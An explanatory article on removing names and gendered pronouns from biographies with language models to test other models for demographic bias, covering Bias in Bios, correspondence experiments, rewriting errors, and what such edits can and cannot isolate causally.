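# Removing names and gendered pronouns from text with a language model: does it isolate demographic bias?

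## Why remove names and pronouns before testing a model for bias?

Tests for demographic bias check whether a language model answers differently about people because of their gender or ethnicity. Many researchers run these tests on real biographies and résumés. They first remove names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr." and "Ms.", and some use another language model to do this. They then test on the edited text directly, or insert new names and compare the answers.

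*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) includes a made-up biography that opens "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" and mentions a degree with honours from Lehigh University in 1998 and years of work in weight-loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. Suppose a model recommends a salary of $80,000 from this biography and $84,000 from the biography of a male nurse who has run an intensive-care ward (he and all the salaries here are invented for this example). The model may have recommended less for Nancy Lee because she is a woman, or because it gave more weight to experience in intensive care and management, or both. If changing "Nancy" to "Mark" and "she" to "he" in her biography raises the recommendation to $81,000, then $1,000 of the difference goes with the name and pronoun, and the other $3,000 goes with what the two nurses have done and how their biographies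 describe it.

Real biographies of men and women differ in content. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this is because men and women may present themselves differently and may specialise in different parts of the same occupation. Other people's wording may also contribute, since the subject of a web biography may not have written it.

Official audits have the same problem. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues computed such ratios for a model's ratings of 801 applicants to teaching jobs in Texas. They point out that the ratios alone cannot show whether the model is biased or one group of applicants is better qualified.

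### The correspondence experiment

Social scientists had this problem long before language models existed. A labour survey contains only some of what an employer sees, so two workers who look alike to the researcher may look quite different to the employer. The standard way to avoid this is a correspondence experiment, in which researchers send out written applications that match in every respect relevant to the job and differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and then compare the responses. The design assumes, as Gaebler and colleagues explain, that otherwise identical people from different groups should receive similar decisions. Researchers and government agencies have used it for at least fifty years to study hiring, housing and prosecutors' charging decisions.

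The best-known case is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They took real résumés from two job-search sites and removed each person's name and contact details. To protect the owners further, they replaced Boston schools and employers with Chicago ones, and vice versa. They chose names from Massachusetts birth records that were much more frequent among Black or among white babies, asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each name, and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that people did not associate with the intended race. Then they assigned the names at random and sent nearly 5,000 résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements.

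Assigning the names at random allows a causal conclusion. The same résumé goes out sometimes under a Black-sounding name and sometimes under a White-sounding one, so résumé quality cannot systematically favour either group. Any gap in callbacks beyond chance must come from the names, though they may suggest more than race to an employer. Earlier studies sent matched pairs of actors to interviews, but training cannot make two people identical, and the actors knew what the study was about.

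The design carries over easily to language models, because a researcher can submit one résumé as many times as needed under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used the paired résumés from a large field experiment on American employers and ran 24,024 paired postings through each of fourteen models. To show what is at stake, the paper cites a June 2026 ruling by a federal judge in California that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

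Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They completed each of 2,484 anonymized résumés in twelve ways, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and left work history, education and skills unchanged. Besides names, they added pronouns, honorifics, memberships and, for some groups, a language. They also gave men adjectives like "decisive" and women adjectives like "empathetic". Comparing the male and female versions therefore mixes the effect of the applicant's identity with the effect of the wording, and they had to run a further experiment to separate the two.

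### Why not use templates?

Keita and colleagues used a source that was already anonymous. Without such a source, the easiest way to get the same control is to write a template, which is a text with a gap in it. For example, a researcher can fill the gap in "The ___ said that" with an occupation and record the probabilities the model assigns to "he" and "she" as the next word.

The wording around the gap also affects the measurement. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, tested this with GPT-2, an early language model. In their templates, the average difference between the two probabilities was 0.006 with the verb "wanted" and 0.040 with "desired". Much of the difference remained when they replaced the occupation with "person", so the occupations could hardly account for all of it. They recommended using sentences from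 Wikipedia instead, which averaged 16 words, compared with about four for the templates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded existing templates by hand without changing their meaning. The resulting changes in bias scores ranged from an 81% decrease to a 162% increase, depending on the task.

These are old models, but the concern remains. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) finds that the measured separation between demographic groups inside the models is roughly twice as large with templates as with freer paraphrases of the same sentences. Simple tests can also understate bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that details such as a company's name and a description of its culture brought out biases in hiring decisions that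 simpler prompts had not shown.

Natural wording does not solve the problem if each group's wording is different. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from a set of decision scenarios worded separately for each demographic group. One scenario, about 60-year-old military recruits, describes the white woman as "elderly" and the Black woman as "young". Typing errors were also more common for some groups than for others. The paper cites these defects as a reason to return to templates.

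Real résumés have a similar weakness. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bias in the Tails* that real résumés differ in education, career, skills and writing style all at once, which makes the effect of a demographic signal hard to identify. They instead assembled synthetic résumés from the US Department of Labor's standard descriptions of occupational tasks. Another option is to remove whatever identifies the person's group from a real text, leave the remaining sentences as written, and use the same sentences for every name. This would give a researcher the control of a template with the detail of a real text, provided that the removal changes nothing else.

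### The Bias in Bios dataset

Much of this work draws on one collection of biographies, which De-Arteaga and colleagues built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their program searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that began with two capitalised words, as a name does, followed by "is a" or "is an" and the title of an occupation. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies in English. Professors account for 118,400 of them and rappers, the smallest group, for 1,406. The median length is 72 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks).

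The original task was to predict the occupation. The first sentence states it, so the classifier gets only the text that follows. For Nancy Lee, it would have to predict "nurse" from the degree and the list of clinical experience.

De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns in their biography, without asking the subjects. They could do this because people usually write professional biographies in the third person, using gendered pronouns. They regard the label as probably self-identified, because subjects often write these biographies themselves or have someone who knows them do it. They also acknowledge that a binary label leaves out people who fit neither category. The copy of *Bias in Bios* that many researchers download, posted by LabHC on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, labels 53.9% of the biographies male and 46.1% female.

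After using pronouns to assign the gender label, De-Arteaga and colleagues made a version without gender by deleting the subject's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". Microsoft, which hosts the code for rebuilding the dataset, describes in its notes a gender field "determined from the pronouns" and a scrubbed text without the name and the obvious gender words.

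Once the pronouns are gone, a reader can no longer check the gender label against the text and has to trust the separate field. The label records how a web page referred to somebody, which is the signal that the editing removes, so "a woman's biography" in this literature means a biography that originally used "she". Pronouns also don't indicate ethnicity. Microsoft's notes list a field for gender but none for ethnicity, so a researcher who wants to study ethnicity with these biographies has to add a signal of it, normally a name.

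### Indicators, proxies and two models

De-Arteaga and colleagues use the term "explicit gender indicators" for information that makes it possible to determine gender, such as first names and gendered pronouns. Here, "explicit indicators" are words that state or directly signal a person's gender or ethnicity. Neutral text is text with these indicators removed or replaced.

A "neutral" text can still contain clues about the person. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deleting gender words to putting candidates behind a curtain in a blind orchestra audition. The sound of the candidates' shoes could still reveal their gender, so some orchestras rolled out a carpet or asked candidates to take their shoes off. Biographies can similarly contain proxies, which are remaining details, such as a hobby, a college or a choice of words, from which a reader or a model can guess the person's group.

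Researchers disagree on how much to remove, so "neutral text" can mean rather different things in different studies. The deletion list for Bias in Bios leaves in "husband" and "mother", although both can reveal the subject's gender about as clearly as a pronoun. Gaebler and colleagues redacted such family words. They also replaced the applicants' colleges, because a women's college or a historically Black one could conflict with the new name they planned to insert.

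A study may use language models in two roles. The rewriter edits the text before the test, and the tested model is the one whose bias the researcher wants to measure. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o as the rewriter, in two stages, and then tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. A researcher could also use the same model for both roles.

### Three uses of neutral text

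People do three different things with neutral text, and a finding about one of them often gets taken for a finding about another.

The most familiar reason to remove names is blinding. An employer removes the names from applications, hoping for a fairer decision, and gives only the neutral text to the person or program that decides, without putting any names back in. Nghiem and colleagues discuss name-blind recruitment as a possible remedy for bias, separately from their own experiment with neutral biographies.

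A researcher may instead want to know how much of a disparity remains once the explicit indicators are gone. The researcher keeps the original gender labels and measures the residual gap, which is the difference in outcomes between men's and women's neutral texts. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' version, the gap for surgeons, for example, is the share of female surgeons whom a classifier correctly identifies as surgeons, minus the same share for male surgeons. This measure still has the problem from Nancy Lee's biography. A model that infers gender from proxies and marks women down can produce the same residual gap as one that scores some specialisms higher than others. Showing that a model can predict the group does not establish which explanation is correct. *Beyond the Name* (2026), a study of how much ethnic information remains in de-identified résumés, warns that recovering this information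 does not establish an effect on hiring decisions.

Name reinsertion applies the correspondence experiment to natural text. The researcher fills the placeholder where the name was with names that signal different groups. Nghiem and colleagues put each of 320 first names into each of 560 biographies, ten men's and ten women's for each of the 28 occupations. The subject's own gender no longer matters to the comparison, because every biography appears under both male and female names. The comparison measures a cue effect, which is the change in the tested model's answer when only the explicit indicators change.

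Gaebler and colleagues describe a hypothetical hiring program that deletes names and pronouns before it rates anyone. An auditor who varies the names will correctly find that they have no effect, since they are removed before the rating. But the program could still penalise women whose gender it infers from the rest of the application, and testing more names would not reveal this.

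## How does a language model carry out the rewriting?

To put many different names into a real biography, a researcher needs a version that reads sensibly with any of them. Nghiem and colleagues made such versions from 560 *Bias in Bios* texts of 80 to 120 words, which they drew at random within each occupation and gender. The 80-word minimum is the 75th percentile for length, so these biographies are longer than most and have more room for relevant details.

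### Two prompts and a dentist

GPT-4o (version of 13 May 2024) then edited each biography twice. The first prompt describes the text as a person's biography and gives instructions to replace that person's name with a placeholder wherever it appears, but to keep pronouns such as "he" and "she" and all other people's names. A short worked example about a man called John Doe follows the instructions.

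The worked example contradicts the instruction. It ends with "Say hi to Joe", which the sample answer changes to "Say hi to name". Joe may be a slip for John, but as printed he seems to be a different person. A model that copied the example would also replace the names of colleagues and relatives with the placeholder. Once the researchers filled it in, a candidate who had trained under Joe Ortiz might appear to have trained under someone with the candidate's own name.

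The second prompt asks the model to change gendered pronouns to "they", "their" and "them" "when appropriate", to keep other details the same and to return only the revised passage. It lists the pronouns to replace as "he/his/him" and "he/her/her", presumably a misprint for "she/her/her". Neither prompt mentions titles or gendered nouns such as "actress" and "wife".

Nghiem and colleagues print one dentist's biography after each stage. After the first, it opens "{name} earned his dental degree from the University of Oklahoma", then later mentions "{name} and his staff" and invites the reader to "visit his website". The second stage changes "his" to "their" in all three phrases. The two printed versions are otherwise identical, apart from a space before an apostrophe.

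This text was easy to edit. All three pronouns are "his", which "their" can replace without changing a verb. The biography also mentions no other individual, so it doesn't show what GPT-4o did with people like Joe. The paper does not print the text from before the first stage, so readers can check the pronoun replacement but not the name replacement.

Nghiem and colleagues also removed web addresses and social media links, which might suggest a gender. They added the sentence "The candidate's name is {name}" to the start of every biography, because some had never contained a name. For each test, they replaced the placeholder with a first name and left the pronouns neutral, so the tested model would read that Lakisha or Brett "earned their dental degree".

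A language model writes out the whole biography again, whereas a find-and-replace command changes only the listed words. The model can therefore make off-target edits (changes besides the one requested) anywhere in the text, and editing in two stages gives it two chances to do so. But it can also use context to identify "Nancy", "Dr. Lee" and "Nancy Lee" as the same person, or to change "she has" to "they have".

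Nghiem and colleagues checked by hand that all 560 finished texts were gender-neutral and still matched the relevant details of the originals. They do not report an error rate, so we don't know how many texts they had to correct or what was wrong with them. This information matters most to anyone who wants to use the same prompts on too many biographies to check by hand.

### Deleting and replacing words by rule

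The older method, which De-Arteaga and colleagues used, deletes words on a fixed list and needs no language model. In Nancy Lee's biography, it leaves "graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998" and "has years of experience in weight loss surgery" without subjects.

This did not harm the simplest of their classifiers, which only recorded which words a biography contained, but a language model would be reading broken English. Researchers who delete words can repair the grammar afterwards. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, removed individual symptoms from medical questions and then ran every shortened text through a model trained to correct grammar. This repair is another rewriting step and can introduce its own errors.

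Replacing words keeps the sentences whole. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) replaced every gendered word with its female form in 8,992 letters recommending applicants to an American anaesthesiology residency. Placeholders had already replaced the applicants' names. Their program searched for a long list of words, including "father", "actor" and "fraternity", along with plurals and contractions such as "she's". They considered using "they" but decided that it might disrupt the grammar, whereas "he has" becomes "she has" with no change to the verb.

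Every letter then describes a woman. Alexander and colleagues could therefore test whether a classifier could still tell men's letters from women's when the explicit indicators no longer differed. The same letters would not suit name reinsertion, because inserting "Brett" would pair a man's name with a woman's pronouns.

*Bias Aware AI*, a 2026 report by Saran and George from the University at Buffalo, describes a more ambitious set of rules for rewriting Wikipedia biographies and *New York Times* obituaries. The program first changes titles such as "Mr." and "Mrs." to "Mx.". It then changes gendered pronouns to forms of "they", using existing code for gender-neutral English and the project's own algorithm. Finally, it replaces the subject's name with "This person" and gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "son" or "daughter" with "child" and "chairman" with "chairperson". It finds names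 with a tagger, a program that labels the people, places and organisations in a text. If the tagger finds no name, the rewriting program replaces the first two words of the text, since these texts nearly always begin with the subject's name.

The table shows the results of applying each procedure by hand to an invented sentence, "Ana Lee says she is the first actress to run the theatre." These results assume that every step works exactly as described.

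| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | Lee says is the first actress to run the theatre. |
| Female forms throughout (Alexander and colleagues) | FIRST_NAME LAST_NAME says she is the first actress to run the theatre. |
| Neutral words throughout (Saran and George) | This person says they are the first performer to run the theatre. |
| Two prompts (Nghiem and colleagues) | {name} says they are the first actress to run the theatre. |

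Only the Buffalo rules remove all the explicit indicators, but they also change a fact. If male actors ran the theatre before Ana Lee, she is the first actress to do so but not the first performer. The two prompts preserve the fact but reveal her gender, unless GPT-4o goes beyond its instructions or a person later catches the word "actress".

After word lists, but before researchers began prompting general-purpose models, they trained models specifically to rewrite text with "they". One of these, the NeuTral Rewriter of 2021, is still in use. Ghosh and colleagues used it to make the "they" versions of their medical questions, but prompted Llama 3.1 405B, a large general-purpose model, to swap "he" and "she".

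### Where the errors come from

Names cause trouble for every method. Deleting only the first name leaves middle names, which can reveal gender (as "Marie" does), and surnames, which can suggest ethnicity. Saran and George found that their tagger did not consistently recognise non-Western names or names with several parts. In one case it missed the surname "Saldivar", which then appeared in a language model's output as a reason to think that the subject was male. Removing the first two words of a biography can also fail, since a biography that began "Maria del Carmen Ruiz" would still contain "Carmen Ruiz".

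Language models also miss some names. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, tested twelve models on more than 12,000 real but uncommon names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, an organisation, a mineral, a syndrome or a bacterium. The models' recall (the share of names they detected) was 20–40% lower than for popular American first names. For example, several well-known models mistook the surname "Adomite" for a substance in a sentence about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site.

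Pham and colleagues wrote their sentences so that each name could refer to a person or a thing. A biography that begins with a name and occupation is much less ambiguous, so a rewriter should miss fewer names in *Bias in Bios* than these figures suggest. But the names it missed would still mostly be unusual ones. If a surname such as Saldivar stays in a biography used to test for ethnic bias, the researcher is then testing "Emily" and "Lakisha" in a text that already suggests a third ethnic group.

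Gendered pronouns in English do not map one-to-one onto neutral ones. "Her" can correspond to "them" (as in "the hospital hired her") or to "their" (as in "her degree"), whereas men's texts use "him" for the first and "his" for the second. Saran and George's list of replacements pairs "her" with "them". A program that followed the list literally would write "them degree", and would make this mistake only in texts that contained "her", most of them women's. The existing code they used may well avoid this, but such an error could add a new difference between men's and women's texts, when the editing is meant to remove such differences.

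When a pronoun changes to "they", its verbs have to change too, even those several words away. "She teaches in Boston and writes for children" should become "They teach in Boston and write for children", but a rule that corrects only the verb next to the pronoun will miss "writes". Contractions can be ambiguous. "She's" can mean "she is" or "she has", so "she's working" becomes "they're working" but "she's worked" becomes "they've worked". When the subject is the placeholder, the verb must stay singular. A good language model handles most of this without special instructions.

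When a text mentions several people, changing every pronoun to "they" can make it unclear who is meant, even if the grammar is fluent. Suppose a biography states that an architect founded a firm with Maria Ortiz after she left Chicago. If the architect is a man, "she" clearly refers to Ortiz. If "she" becomes "they", the person who left may be Ortiz, the architect or both. The Buffalo rules are written for sentences about one person and send other cases to the project's own algorithm. Nghiem and colleagues' second prompt does not specify whose pronouns to change, so the result depends on how GPT-4o interprets "when appropriate".

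Models can also misread a singular "they" as plural. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite 640 short texts in a journalistic or a humorous style. When one text referred to a roofer as "they", Gemini wrote "These guys". In another, a neighbour called Mr. Jackson became "the Jacksons". Mistakes like these, together with several others that the main measurements did not count, made up 2.2% of the data.

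More often, the models added a gender, tending to introduce "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor when the original had used "they" or no pronoun. Kotek and colleagues had not asked for neutral text, so their results do not measure how well GPT-4o follows an instruction to neutralise. However, they show that rewriting text after it has been neutralised can reintroduce gender. A researcher who wants to shorten or restyle the biographies should do so before removing the gendered words, or check them again afterwards.

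Even with a better model, the researcher has to decide how to handle quotations and put that choice in the prompt. If a dentist's biography quotes a patient saying "she saved my life", the model can either change the patient's words or leave the dentist's gender in the text. Neither of Nghiem and colleagues' prompts mentions quotations. By default, models may treat quoted words differently from the surrounding text. In one of Kotek and colleagues' texts, both the narration and a quoted remark refer to a Mrs. Thompson as "they". GPT-4o changed the pronoun to "she" in the narration but kept "they" in the quotation.

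A word list replaces gendered nouns regardless of how they are used. Alexander and colleagues' list contains "father", so it would change "the father of modern anaesthesia" to "the mother of modern anaesthesia". Leaving gendered nouns off the list avoids this error but also leaves "actress" unchanged. A language model can distinguish these uses, but only if its instructions cover nouns.

### Checking the result

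Searching for leftover pronouns is not enough to check a rewrite, because an empty page would pass. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, ran into this problem with the usual scoring of an established test in which models change "he" and "she" to "they" in *Bias in Bios* texts. They replaced that scoring with a score out of 100 that accounts for both the pronouns changed and the other words kept.

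Li and colleagues gave five small, freely available models a plain prompt that asked for the new pronouns and the person's occupation. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B scored 98.0 and 98.4, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B scored about 93 and 94, and Gemma3-4B scored 41.3. When they amplified Gemma3-4B's attention to selected words in the prompt, its score rose to 93.8, so it probably scored low more because it didn't follow the instruction than because it couldn't edit pronouns. Size alone would not have predicted the low score, since Qwen3-4B did well with the same prompt. It is therefore sensible to test the particular rewriter on a sample of the texts it will edit.

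Other researchers check each rewritten text and discard the failures. In an early example, *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) used a language model to remove references to a religion or another identity from internet comments. The model generated up to sixteen versions of each comment. The researchers kept a version if it scored above 0.5 on two measures of similarity to the original, one for wording and one for meaning, and if a classifier detected no remaining reference to the identity. People then rated the remaining versions.

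Fryer and colleagues kept the limits loose because they wanted varied examples. When asked to make a comment "not about Muslims", the model changed headscarves to yarmulkes and a Muslim woman to a Jewish man. Changing gender along with religion may be acceptable for finding faults in a filter for toxic comments, but it would ruin the comparison in a test for gender bias.

The strictest procedure in recent work is in Rickman's (2025) *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, which started with 2,030 descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers in London. Rickman removed near-duplicates, texts too long for his hardware and texts that would describe a different situation if the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. He then instructed Llama 3 to reproduce each description exactly. It did so almost perfectly, but corrected spelling,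 punctuation and typing errors. Llama 3 then produced the gender-swapped version from this corrected copy, so the corrections appear in both versions.

Rickman next had a program compare the two versions sentence by sentence. It ignored gendered words and very common words such as "the", and it rejected any pair that differed in the number of sentences or in the number of words in a sentence. After all exclusions, 617 pairs remained. The comparison catches additions and omissions, but it could miss a substitution, such as "moderate" for "severe", because the word count would stay the same. Llama 3 was also one of the models Rickman later tested, so it was summarising text it had written.

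Measures of meaning can also miss small changes. In a résumé audit, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarity scores of at least 97% between each résumé before and after editing. People had corrected the formatting and incomplete anonymisation by hand, and the study kept only the five most similar résumés in each of 24 job categories. A high score rules out large changes, but changing "led" to "helped" in a long résumé would barely lower the score and could still affect a salary.

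A record of the individual edits would be more useful. *UnBias-Plus* (2026), a toolkit for rewriting biased language, gives the exact position of each phrase it flags and a suggested replacement, along with a full neutral version. Its evaluation covers fidelity of meaning, overlap in wording, length and invented content. Someone preparing biographies could apply the replacements one at a time and leave every other character unchanged. Even without such a tool, an ordinary document-comparison program can list every word that a rewriter changed. For the dentist's biography, the list would have three entries and perhaps a change in spacing.

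## What would it mean to isolate demographic bias?

A researcher who compares a model's answers to men's and women's biographies could be measuring any of three quantities, which can differ a good deal for the same model and texts. To distinguish them, we can write a biography as T(e, c, s), where e is the explicit indicators, c is the substantive content, such as degrees, jobs and specialisms, and s is the style. Style is separate from content because two people with the same career may describe it differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn profiles in which women were more modest than men about their accomplishments. The tested model's answer is f(T), which could be a salary, or a 1 when the model names the right occupation and a 0 when it doesn't.

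Nancy Lee's biography has content c₁ and style s₁. The biography of the male nurse who ran an intensive-care ward has c₂ and s₂. Suppose a researcher gives each biography female, neutral and male words in turn, and the model recommends these salaries (all invented):

| Biography | Female words | Neutral words | Male words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy Lee (c₁, s₁) | $80,000 | $80,500 | $81,000 |
| Male nurse (c₂, s₂) | $82,000 | $83,000 | $84,000 |

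The total gap compares the two original biographies, the residual gap compares their neutral versions, and the cue effect compares two versions of the same biography.

| Quantity | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total gap | f(T(male, c₂, s₂)) − f(T(female, c₁, s₁)) | $4,000 |
| Residual gap | f(T(neutral, c₂, s₂)) − f(T(neutral, c₁, s₁)) | $2,500 |
| Cue effect | f(T(male, c, s)) − f(T(female, c, s)) | $1,000 for Nancy Lee, $2,000 for the male nurse |

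A real study would average each quantity over many biographies. These formulas subtract the women's figure from the men's to keep the numbers positive, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues subtract the men's from the women's. When applied to biographies with the names and pronouns left in, their simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a total gap of 16.5 percentage points.

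Subtracting the residual gap from the total gap does not reliably give the effect of the gendered words. In the example, the subtraction gives $1,500, which equals the average of the two cue effects only because each neutral salary lies exactly halfway between the female and male ones. If neutral wording gave Nancy Lee $80,200 instead, the residual gap would be $2,800 and the subtraction would give $1,200, although neither cue effect would have changed.

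The cue effect also depends on whose biographies the researcher edits. Giving Nancy Lee male words accounts for $1,000 of the $4,000 total gap, whereas giving the male nurse female words accounts for $2,000. Both calculations are correct, so the share of the gap due to gendered words has no single value. Nghiem and colleagues put every name into biographies of both men and women, so their averages cover both cases.

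De-Arteaga and colleagues also state that removing the indicators would eliminate the residual gap for every classifier only if, within each occupation, every possible neutral text were as common among women as among men. A particular model could still show no residual gap without this, either because it doesn't use the remaining differences or because they happen to offset each other.

### Different words or a different person?

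De-Arteaga and colleagues ran an early version of the cue-effect experiment. They removed first names from the biographies, swapped the other gender indicators for their opposites and left everything else unchanged. The swap changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the simplest classifier, and for 12.2% and 4.6% with two others. The simplest classifier labelled some female rappers correctly only after the swap. Before the swap, it had labelled 14.7% of these women as models.

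The swap shows what a classifier would predict if the biography had used the other gender's words. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish this from what the classifier would predict if the person had been the other gender. They consider the second question arguably more interesting, but note that answering it would mean changing everything else correlated with gender.

In the notation, the first question about Nancy Lee concerns f(T(male, c₁, s₁)). The second concerns f(T(male, c\*, s\*)), where c\* and s\* are the content and style of the biography she would have had as a man. As a man, she might have become a surgeon, or stayed in nursing and run a ward, and the biography's writer might have described the same career in other words. Editing can set e to any value, but it can't reveal c\* or s\*, which depend on a life that never happened. A researcher could use a language model to invent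 the missing biography, but the test would then partly measure the rewriting model's stereotypes about men's careers.

In the 1970s, Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, and women sometimes did slightly better. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use the case to explain the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams. In Pearl's diagram, one path runs directly from sex to admission, and another runs from sex through choice of department to admission.

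One way to isolate the direct effect is to imagine everyone applying to the mathematics department, first with "male" on the form and then with "female". This measures the controlled direct effect and resembles a template test, in which every candidate has the same content. Another way is to let applicants keep the departments they chose and change only the word on the form. This measures the natural direct effect and resembles changing the gendered words in real biographies. Neither method measures how a woman would have fared if she had been a man, since she might then have applied to a different department.

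### Where the rewriter's errors go

Off-target edits turn c and s into something slightly different, c′ and s′. How much this matters depends on which texts the researcher compares.

Name reinsertion compares f(T(Emily, c′, s′)) with f(T(Lakisha, c′, s′)). If the rewriter dropped a degree from the biography, the degree is missing from both versions. A model that ignored names would give the same answer for both, apart from random variation, however badly the rewriter had garbled the text. The rewriter's errors alone therefore can't create a difference between names.

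They do change which texts the result applies to. The experiment measures the cue effect in the rewritten biographies, and the two nurses show that this effect can vary with content. For example, a model might rely more on names when a biography contains little else, so a rewriter that trimmed details could make the cue effect larger than it is in the originals. A related problem arises if the rewriter misses a word like "actress". The word appears under every name, but it fits "Emily" and clashes with "Brett", so the difference between the model's answers for those two names may partly reflect the clash.

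All this assumes that every name goes into the same neutral text. If the rewriter writes a male version and a female version separately, it can make a mistake in only one of them. Rickman's sentence-by-sentence comparison of the two versions guards against some of these mistakes.

Comparing a biography with its rewrite offers no such protection, because the indicators, content and style may all have changed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, analyse this problem for reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. They define the rewriting error as the score of the actual rewrite minus the score of a perfect one that changes only the intended attribute. Nobody can measure this error directly, because nobody has the perfect rewrite. They observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors, whatever attribute it is changing, so comparing originals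 with rewrites also measures the effect of those corrections. Reber and colleagues avoid this by comparing rewrites with other rewrites.

The residual gap is an intermediate case. Every text in the comparison is a rewrite, but the men's and women's texts are different. The rewriting errors cancel only if they change the model's answers by the same amount on average for both groups.

An invented example shows how large the problem can be. A classifier predicts occupations from the original biographies of equal numbers of men and women. A language model then rewrites each biography twice, once instructed to keep the gendered words and once instructed to remove them.

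| Text | Men correct | Women correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| Rewritten, gendered words kept | 78% | 71% | 7 |
| Rewritten, gendered words removed | 77% | 72% | 5 |

A researcher with only the first and last rows would conclude that removing the gendered words had halved the gap. The middle row shows that 3 points of the 5-point drop came from the rewriting itself, and only 2 from removing the words. Perhaps the rewriter gave modest and boastful biographies the same polished tone. The problem would be hard to spot from the classifier's overall accuracy, which is 75% for the originals and 74.5% for both rewrites.

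This calculation assumes that the model made the same off-target edits both times. The researcher can ensure this by taking the version that keeps the gendered words and removing those words by hand or with a word list. The sample also needs to be large enough. Nghiem and colleagues had 280 biographies of each gender, so one percentage point is about three people. The 2 points from removing the words would be a net change of about three men and three women, which could easily be chance.

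### Can gender or race change on its own?

Each of these designs treats gender or ethnicity as something a researcher can change while the rest of the biography stays the same. Correspondence experiments use the same idea, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that algorithmic fairness criteria and American law do too. *Causal Inference and the Assessment of Racial Discrimination*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, defines the researcher's task as finding out what would have happened to a nonwhite person if he or she had been white.

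Many statisticians doubt that this question has an answer, for two reasons that Kohler-Hausmann (2019) explains in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. First, they require a cause to be something that one could in principle do to a person, and nobody can change an applicant's race when the application arrives. Second, a person has a race from birth, so their schooling, income and manner of speaking may be partly effects of race. Holding these fixed would remove part of what the researcher wants to measure.

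The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, goes around New York in white make-up and gets a $50,000 bank loan without showing identification. In the statisticians' view, it makes no sense to ask how a white Eddie Murphy would have fared with everything else about him unchanged, because living as a Black man in America shaped everything else.

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying how people perceive a trait instead of the trait itself. A researcher can change the name on an application to influence whether a decision-maker perceives the applicant as Black or white, then study how the decision-maker responds. For a language model, the moment of perception is when it processes the name.

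In a 2007 blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner explains that this solution works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened before that first perception. American law typically does this for employers, who don't have to answer for discrimination an applicant faced at school. But if a university spent less on women's sports because its female students were less interested, we might not excuse it, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped their interests.

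The same choice affects which of the three quantities a researcher should report. If a hospital is responsible only for how its software responds to Nancy Lee's name and pronouns, the cue effect is the right measure. But if hospitals have long favoured men when choosing who runs a ward, the male nurse's management experience is partly a product of that discrimination. The cue effect excludes this discrimination because it holds his experience fixed, while the total and residual gaps include it, along with differences unrelated to discrimination.

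Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that researchers should divide race into elements rather than treat it as a single property. Some of these elements, such as a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect, are easy to vary. In their 2025 slides on the paper, Wasow and Sen call this a partial solution. In a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, they also prefer to speak of a "signal" of race, because an experimenter controls what subjects see but not what they perceive. Similarly, a researcher can put "Lakisha" into a biography without knowing what a language model will infer from it. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, recommends measuring which social identity a signal conveys before interpreting its effect.

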